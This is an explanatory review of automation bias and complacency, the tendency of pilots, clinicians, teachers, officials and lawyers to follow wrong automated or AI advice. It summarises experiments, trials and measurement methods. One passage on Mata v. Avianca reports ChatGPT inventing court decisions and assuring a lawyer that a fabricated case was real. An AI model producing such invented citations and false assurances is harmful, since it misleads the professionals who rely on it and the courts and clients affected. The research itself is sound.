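# Automation bias and the erosion of human supervision when AI tools are added

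## What is automation bias, and how does it differ from sensible reliance?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, an electrocardiograph prints a trace of the heart's electrical activity alongside a computed interpretation. Sometimes the interpretation is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, but the trace doesn't show it. A doctor who can read the trace has the evidence to reject the interpretation. Yet *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients got heart-rhythm and anti-clotting drugs they did not need.

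Automation bias has become more important because organisations keep adding AI tools to work that people already check. An AI tool here means software that advises, flags, drafts or records as part of work for which a person remains responsible. People usually argue that such a tool is safe because a person stays in charge and will catch its mistakes. How well that argument holds depends on what people do once they have the tool.

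Supervision means a person watching and checking people, work or a system, with the power to step in. Review means a person checking a single output, alert or record. For example, a charge nurse supervises a night shift and reviews a medication chart.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because one assumes it is working. An anaesthetist who looks at a monitor less often because its alarm has always sounded on time is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias affects the decision itself and produces two kinds of error: commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

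*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both commission and omission errors in one simulated system. The researchers gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree a series of invented patients, each with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software raised a false alarm over a safe drug and gave no alert for the dangerous one. Withholding the safe drug after the false alarm was a commission error, and prescribing the dangerous drug was an omission error. Students could open a standard drug reference with one click at any time, and the researchers had told them to double-check with it. Omission errors are probably harder to notice afterwards, since they leave no bad advice on file.

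### Origins in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where by the early 1990s manufacturers and regulators had automated much of the airliner cockpit, largely to cut human error. Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the automation was also creating new errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early result from Mosier's group. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. By 1998 Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues had defined automation bias as the use of automated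 cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

One objection, at least to the omission findings, is that people miss things on instrument panels anyway, so the pilots who overlooked an unannounced fault might have overlooked it without automation.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that in an experiment they published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The other half were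 the control group. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

On the six unannounced events, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) and the unaided students 0.18 (3%), though both groups had identical events and gauges. The objection therefore fails for this task, because students with no aid to wait for caught nearly everything. The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and almost a quarter of them obeyed all six. The unaided students cannot be compared on this measure because they had no instructions to obey. The aided students followed the aid this often even though they underestimated its reliability at announcing events, putting it at about 81% when the true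 figure was 94%.

In a less often quoted result from the same experiment, the aided group did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If those rates held for a worse aid, the gain would disappear once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. They might not hold, because people may well grow warier of an aid that fails more often. The participants were also students earning course credit in something close to a video game, so the experiment doesn't establish the size of the effect among working professionals. It does establish that an aid can raise people's total performance and, in the same hour, lead them to make errors they would rarely have made without it.

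### One problem or two?

Research on complacency had developed alongside the research on bias, mostly through studies of people monitoring automated equipment. In 2010 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the two literatures together and argued that complacency and bias largely overlap because both depend on attention. People have limited attention and usually several jobs competing for it, so they give less to a system that seems to work. A person monitoring the system then notices a fault late or never, which is called complacency, while a person using its advice to make a decision skips the cross-check, which is called bias. On this account, both result from trusting the system more than it deserves.

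"Attention" must mean more than looking. Lyell and colleagues note that some people in earlier experiments opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Human-factors researchers call this looking but not seeing. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar distinction between two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the output without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the output anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey thought the findings were too limited to settle whether people in the second case weigh the contradicting evidence and discount it, or never properly take it in. A rule that makes reviewers open the file can only help with the weak form.

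*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that researchers still disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are distinct, and it uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. Doing so obscures a practical difference. An organisation can detect complacency before anything has gone wrong by recording how often people check the tool's output, but to detect bias it needs cases in which the tool was wrong.

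### Why following advice is not in itself a bias

How much weight a tool deserves depends on how accurate it is compared with the person using it. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a professional working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool will be right and the professional wrong in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse will happen in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the tool is right 19 times out of 23, or 83% of the time. A professional with nothing else to go on does best by deferring to the tool, and the errors that result are not evidence of automation bias.

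Now suppose that the trace, scan or file is unusually clear, and that on cases this clear the professional is right 99% of the time while the tool is only as accurate as usual. The tool is right and the professional wrong in 0.95% of cases, and the reverse happens in 4.95%. When they disagree, the tool is now right only about 16% of the time, so deferring to it is a mistake even though its track record hasn't changed. A general reputation for accuracy is a good guide when a person knows little about the case, but not when they have clear evidence in front of them.

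Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised it as contradictory with proper effort. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be biased, but one who had no contradicting sign available is only unlucky. They exclude errors made when the workload leaves no realistic time to check. They also exclude people who defer to protect themselves, such as judges who doubt a risk-scoring tool but follow its score because doing so is safer for their careers.

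These distinctions are fair to the individual but hard for an outside observer to apply, because the sign-off on a wrong answer looks the same whether the reviewer was rushed, frightened or biased. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs some record of what the reviewer looked at and how long they had.

### How researchers measure it

One wrong decision after wrong advice is very weak evidence of automation bias, because the person might have got it wrong unaided. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing people who received wrong advice with people who received none, or by comparing the same people in both conditions.

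The prescribing experiment shows why errors made with faulty software should be compared with errors made without software. When the software failed to flag a dangerous drug, students prescribed it in 78% of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues also had every student work through scenarios with no alert system, and there they prescribed the dangerous drug 49% of the time. The faulty software accounts for the difference, 29 percentage points. When the alerts worked, students missed the dangerous drug in 8% of scenarios, a large benefit. False alerts accounted for nearly all the cases in which students withheld a safe drug after seeing one. Students withheld the safe drug in 64% of scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7% of scenarios without alerts.

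In a second method, the person judges each case alone, then again after seeing the tool's answer, and the researcher counts the changes in each direction. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 cases, with the 95% tool and the 80% professional from above.

| Person's answer alone | Tool's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | 760 | 0 |
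| Wrong | Right | 190 | 120 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **All cases** | | **1,000** | **906** | **94** |

The 14 cases in the third row show the characteristic error of automation bias, in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing bad advice. In the 120 cases in the second row, the tool helped as intended, and people corrected their wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90.6%, so a manager who looked only at that total would miss the 14 cases where the advice did harm.

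Nor would a count of how often people switch to the tool's answer reveal them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this "switch fraction" among the common measures of reliance. Here it is 134 switches out of 230 disagreements, or 58%, and it lumps the good changes in with the bad. For numerical judgements researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

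A pathologist who first estimates the share of tumour cells in a sample at 40%, sees the tool's figure of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice, but people on average give outside advice only about 0.3. A researcher cannot use the weight to tell a biased shift from a sensible one without also knowing the true answer.

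Even the right-to-wrong count can give very different rates, depending on which cases it is divided by. The 14 bad changes are 1.4% of all cases, but 35% of the 40 cases in which the person's first answer was right. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7% among pathology experts, but they divide by all 560 assisted estimates, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 35%.

The table also shows the opposite failure. In 70 cases the person stuck to a wrong answer though the tool had the right one, which caused five times as many errors as automation bias did. Researchers call this under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when it follows from seeing a system err. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires testing both whether people catch a tool's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. The catch rate, the share of a tool's errors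 that the reviewer finds and corrects, is 26 out of 50 here. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a far higher catch rate but would be useless.

Someone who agreed with the tool every time would be right in 950 cases, compared with 906 for the conscientious reviewer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not call that appropriate reliance, because such a person is merely complying and cannot tell good advice from bad. That seems right, but always agreeing still produces more correct decisions. The reason to employ a reviewer is to catch the 50 cases in which the tool is wrong, and a reviewer who always agrees catches none of them. If those 50 errors are no worse than other errors, the organisation might do better without the review. But total accuracy is the wrong thing to maximise if they include a patient who dies or an innocent person who goes to prison.

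Judging every case twice has two weaknesses. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without a tool, so a few of the 14 may be ordinary inconsistency. Committing to an answer first may also make people more resistant to bad advice than they would be in normal work, where the tool's answer is often on the screen from the start. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between rounds, which should weaken the memory of the first answer. Using a separate group that never sees the tool avoids both problems, but it gives only averages and cannot show which individual answers the advice overturned.

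### The state of the evidence in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats automation bias as an established effect that persists with new AI tools. The older findings it draws on come from aviation and monitoring tasks and concern conventional automation. For generative AI, Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence "has accumulated" since their previous edition in January 2025. They highlight a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

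They do not give a single figure for the size of the bias. They write that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They add that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and that few studies follow the same users over long periods. It is therefore still hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people make decisions.

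## How often do professionals follow a wrong AI answer?

Published figures for how often professionals give a wrong answer after wrong AI advice range from about 14% to about 80%. Some of that range arises because people rely on tools more in some jobs than in others, but much of it arises because researchers count errors differently. Some count only the cases where a person changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, while others count every wrong final answer, including those that people would have got wrong without the tool.

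### Physicians with a partly wrong chatbot

The most direct recent test is a randomised trial from Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual references and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

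Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

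These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, since half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If those who never looked lost nothing, the rest lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

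Some physicians still followed wrong AI answers after the course. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. Researchers have also tried adding a behavioural nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

A bigger limitation is that the trial had no group working without the chatbot. It only compared physicians who received flawed advice with physicians who received good advice. Those given flawed advice could lose points by adopting an error or by missing a correct answer that the chatbot gave the control group. Only the first is automation bias, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would want to know how much of the 14-point difference it explains.

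*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate Pakistani trial that included physicians working without a model. Among the 58 physicians with similar training who completed it, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The 73.3% score with half the advice wrong looks surprisingly good next to 42.6%, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two trials recruited different physicians and may have used cases of different difficulty.

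It is unclear how much good AI advice helps. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in the United States and found almost no gain. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

### Do physicians notice when results contradict the tool?

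In the Pakistani trials, nobody learned whether a diagnosis was right. But in practice, clinicians get some feedback, because patients recover or don't. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments to test whether feedback helps people recognise a bad tool over time.

In the first, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. For each patient they saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, that rated the patient's sensitivity to a new drug as high or low. They decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had healed. The labels had no predictive value, since 70% of patients healed with the drug and 20% without it under either label.

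The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. After all 60 patients, they rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians gave a rating of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients healed with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the favoured patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

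Part of the problem is that physicians who followed the label saw less evidence against it. A physician who treats 89% of 30 favoured patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover on their own. But physicians could more easily have compared the patients they treated under each label. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients under one label and 17 under the other, and the two groups recovered at the same underlying rate. Chance would make that comparison less reliable for any one physician, but it would not push most of 105 physicians in the same direction.

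In the second experiment, the AI labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but not for all of the error. People also tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and no group worked without labels, so the size of that tendency here is unknown.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring might have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the system, so the physicians may have assumed that someone had. That is a fair defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, were no more influenced by the labels than the others were, so an organisation can't assume that staff who are sceptical of AI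 will be safer reviewers.

### Reading images

Researchers wrote the errors in all of these experiments, whereas the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a working tool that made its own mistakes. Its 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and later with the tool. The tool was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest, partly because many came from collections unlike the one it was trained on.

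Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. Across 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched sides to agree with the tool only 67 times. They abandoned a right answer in 38 of these cases and corrected a wrong one in the other 29.

By that measure, the tool did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Both results can be true because a small shift near 25% can change the decision, while a large correction from 80% to 60% does not. Which result matters depends on how the laboratory uses the estimate.

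The countdown did not make spoiled answers more frequent, with 19 in each condition. But the spoiled answers were less accurate under time pressure, off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. This difference is tentative because there were so few cases. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review in which clinicians abandoned correct answers after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a pooled estimate that faulty decision software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

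An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reported much more alarming results. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings that helps decide what care comes next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

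| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The fall from 80% to 20% doesn't measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The researchers acknowledged this, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Unaided readers might have scored well below 80% on the same images, in which case part of the drop would come from losing helpful hints.

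The tool was also simulated, so the study may overstate how often radiologists follow wrong answers in practice. A real system's mistakes have causes, such as dense tissue or an unfamiliar scanner, and radiologists who use it for months may learn when to distrust it, which they cannot do when an experimenter assigns the errors. The study could also understate the problem, because a real system may fail on images that are hard for people too, and those errors would be harder to catch than assigned ones.

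The error rate makes the result even harder to apply elsewhere. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set, so the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of it. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, they would be right on about 77%. But their behaviour might well change, since rarer errors give people less reason to be wary.

Results from screening with a real tool are more encouraging. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would reveal what the readers had missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Any automation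 bias among the radiologists did not cancel out the tool's benefit.

Even so, the bias seems real when a tool misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. The median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had marked the cancer cases as clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which fits the weak form of automation bias.

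### When professionals mostly keep their own answer

German dermatologists behaved quite differently. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 of them 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each picture on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw an AI rating and could adjust their answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and deliberately made it wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

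Dermatologists usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI disagreed, and in 82 of these (14%) the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer. In another 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist accepted the correction in only 139 (10%). Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, while always copying the AI would have given 79%.

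The measured rate of deference also depends on whether a study records an answer before showing the advice. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the AI gave wrong advice on 1,115 cases. Dermatologists were wrong on 546 of them (49%) before they saw the advice and on 625 (56%) afterward, so the AI raised their error rate by 7 percentage points. Without the first answers, the 56% would have looked like heavy deference. The mammography figures may contain a similar share of errors that radiologists would have made alone, but nobody can separate them out.

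The design probably encouraged participants to keep their original answers, since they had committed to an answer first, and moving the slider slightly towards the AI usually didn't change whether the answer counted as right. They also had no patient in front of them and weren't paid to take part. Still, 223 practising specialists is a large sample for this field, and their main failing was ignoring good advice.

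The results were much less reassuring when clinicians could only accept or reject the AI's recommendation. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each reviewed an AI diagnosis and recommendation for 21 invented patients. For 11 of those patients, the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%).

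They did this even though the screen showed them after every case whether the AI had been right. By the end, it had been wrong more often than right. On average they rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy, but they often accepted them anyway. The true acceptance rate may be slightly higher than half, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

Participants in this experiment did not write down their own diagnosis before seeing the recommendation. Most were nurses, and the researchers did not set out to test whether they could diagnose the cases independently. A clinician without a clear view of the case had little basis for questioning the recommendation. The experiment is therefore a poor test of expert diagnosis, though it may reasonably resemble an approval screen, where someone must approve or reject work they haven't done themselves.

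### Would they follow a person just as readily?

People also follow wrong advice from colleagues. To find out whether an AI label makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved either an 8, which made the proposed mark harsh, or a 2, which made it lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI grader, then asked each teacher for a mark.

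When the proposed mark was harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points away if they believed an AI had. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, in the researchers' regression, somewhat larger than the gap between the raw averages. When the proposed mark was lenient, whether teachers believed it came from a colleague or an AI made no clear difference.

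The harsh proposed mark was three points below the fair one. Teachers corrected only about half of that error whichever label they saw, even though the task was easy and the list of correct answers showed them the fair mark. The AI label made this existing tendency to under-correct worse.

The reason for the asymmetry is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as able and responsible. But they also report that teachers on average rated an AI source well below a human one, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding. Megalokonomou comments on the same puzzle in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026): "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

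In experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert.

A second Dutch experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to accept advice that matches an existing prejudice. Even a neutral algorithm cannot make government decisions more neutral, as supporters often hope, if officials choose when to follow it.

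Both of these experiments used ordinary citizens. In a third, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but they also found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That explanation is plausible but untested, and officials may also differ from the public in other ways.

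The Dutch results show that people were about as ready to take wrong advice from a machine as from an expert, not that they resist wrong automated advice. Equal readiness can still be a problem for an organisation adding a tool, because one faulty tool can give the same wrong advice in thousands of cases.

### Invented citations in court

Professionals also accept wrong AI answers outside experiments. Court filings offer unusually clear proof because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and judges put their findings in writing.

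In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance. A few minutes in a legal database would have prevented this commission error. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to every judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions. He objected particularly to the lawyers standing by the citations after the court had questioned them.

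Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it held several hundred decisions.

No one can calculate a rate from that number, because that would require knowing how many invented citations AI tools gave lawyers and how many of those the lawyers filed. The database contains only the ones that an opponent or a judge noticed and a court then wrote about. It omits cases in which a lawyer checks a citation, finds that the cited case doesn't exist and deletes it. Many of the entries concern people representing themselves, who are not professionals. The total could also rise because more lawyers use AI or because judges look harder, even while the average lawyer becomes more careful.

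### Experienced and junior staff

In most of these experiments, experienced people follow wrong advice less often, but they do still follow it. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right more than twice as often as the juniors, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. There were only five of these radiologists, and they averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

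A small study of autism assessment found an even starker contrast. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians judge four real cases each, two of them with a tool that highlighted relevant behaviour in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. But the reported percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, six by trained clinicians and four by trainees.

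More experienced professionals can do worse when the tool is right. In the same study, trainees given correct advice were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. The numbers are again small, but Küper and colleagues found the same tendency among their dermatologists. Those with more experience relied on the AI slightly less whether it was right or wrong, so they kept more of their right answers and more of their wrong ones. Overall, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups: 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

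In pathology, too, Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance fell with experience. On the same 0-to-1 scale as the weight of advice, it dropped by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of seniority. That adds up to about 0.18 between the least and most experienced bands, which is substantial when average reliance is about 0.5.

Age and ease with technology may affect deference to AI differently from professional experience. Among the Greek teachers, the younger, highly educated and technologically confident ones deferred most to the harsh AI mark. An organisation might pick these same people to supervise a new tool.

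### Weighing the harm against the gain

People who often follow wrong advice may still be better off with the tool, because the same willingness to follow helps them when the advice is right. The dermatology experiment allows the net effect to be calculated, since the researchers recorded every answer before and after the advice.

| AI advice | Cases | Right before | Right after | Change in accuracy |
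|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 2,853 | 2,986 | +3.1 points |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 569 | 490 | −7.1 points |
| **All** | **5,352** | **3,422** | **3,476** | **+1.0 point** |

If *e* is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, then:

net change = (1 − *e*) × gain from right advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

The AI was wrong in five of 24 cases, or 21%, so the dermatologists' net gain was 0.79 × 3.1 − 0.21 × 7.1, or about one point. Each piece of wrong advice hurt them more than twice as much as a piece of right advice helped, but right advice was nearly four times as common.

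The net change is zero when *e* equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is roughly 30% for these dermatologists. If the tool were wrong more often than that, they would do better alone. A tool that was wrong only 5% of the time would improve their accuracy by about 2.6 points, provided they kept treating its advice the same way.

Heavier reliance on AI does not necessarily lower the break-even point. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot study in which general practitioners, also diagnosing skin lesions, relied on AI advice far more than the dermatologists did. Their correct diagnoses rose by 13 and 17 points in two sets of cases with right advice, and fell by 24 points with wrong advice. They would therefore break even with a tool that was wrong between 35% and 41% of the time. Both the gain and the loss were several times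 larger than the dermatologists', so the ratio between them changed little. More worryingly, the practitioners' confidence rose by almost six points even after wrong advice, and a doctor who feels surer is presumably less likely to ask a colleague.

The calculation counts a melanoma called benign and a harmless mole called malignant as one error each. The dermatologists changed 142 wrong answers to right ones and 88 right answers to wrong ones. If the average harmful change did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as the average helpful change prevented, the tool did net harm even though accuracy went up. A missed melanoma can easily do more than 1.6 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, so the result depends heavily on which 88 right answers the dermatologists gave up.

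## Why do people check less when a tool is usually right?

People sometimes check a reliable tool less because their attention slips, and sometimes because they decide that checking isn't worth the time. These two causes call for different remedies. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about inattention, with glazed-eyed workers missing the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

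### Competing tasks

The best evidence that other work draws attention away from a tool comes from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

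After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. So they could see the failures, but missed them when they also had to fly an aircraft. An organisation can easily recreate those conditions by adding a tool to save staff time and then filling that time with other work.

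The experiment links missed failures to predictability at least as much as to high reliability, because some participants in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor. People tend to treat the two as the same when they interpret the result, probably because a tool that is usually right is also predictable.

### Long watches and rare errors

Even people with nothing else to do miss more as they keep watching. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Later researchers saw a similar decline in detection among people monitoring semi-automated trains, industrial processes and computer networks.

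This seems to conflict with the flight simulation, where people who only monitored did very well. But those sessions lasted 30 minutes, about when the performance of Mackworth's watchers began to decline, and the participants probably saw failures far more often than the operator of a mature system would.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. Targets are even rarer in many real searches. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reports three to five cancers per 1,000 cases in breast screening, and describes how airports insert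 fake threats into baggage X-rays so that screeners find something more often.

For someone reviewing an AI tool, the tool's errors are the targets, and they become rarer as the tool improves. In Wolfe's figures, people missed 7% of targets when 50 in every 100 images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. They therefore let through 3.5 targets per 100 images at the higher rate, but only 0.3 at the lower. An organisation that replaced a bad tool with a good one could likewise end up with a reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors, but with fewer uncorrected errors overall.

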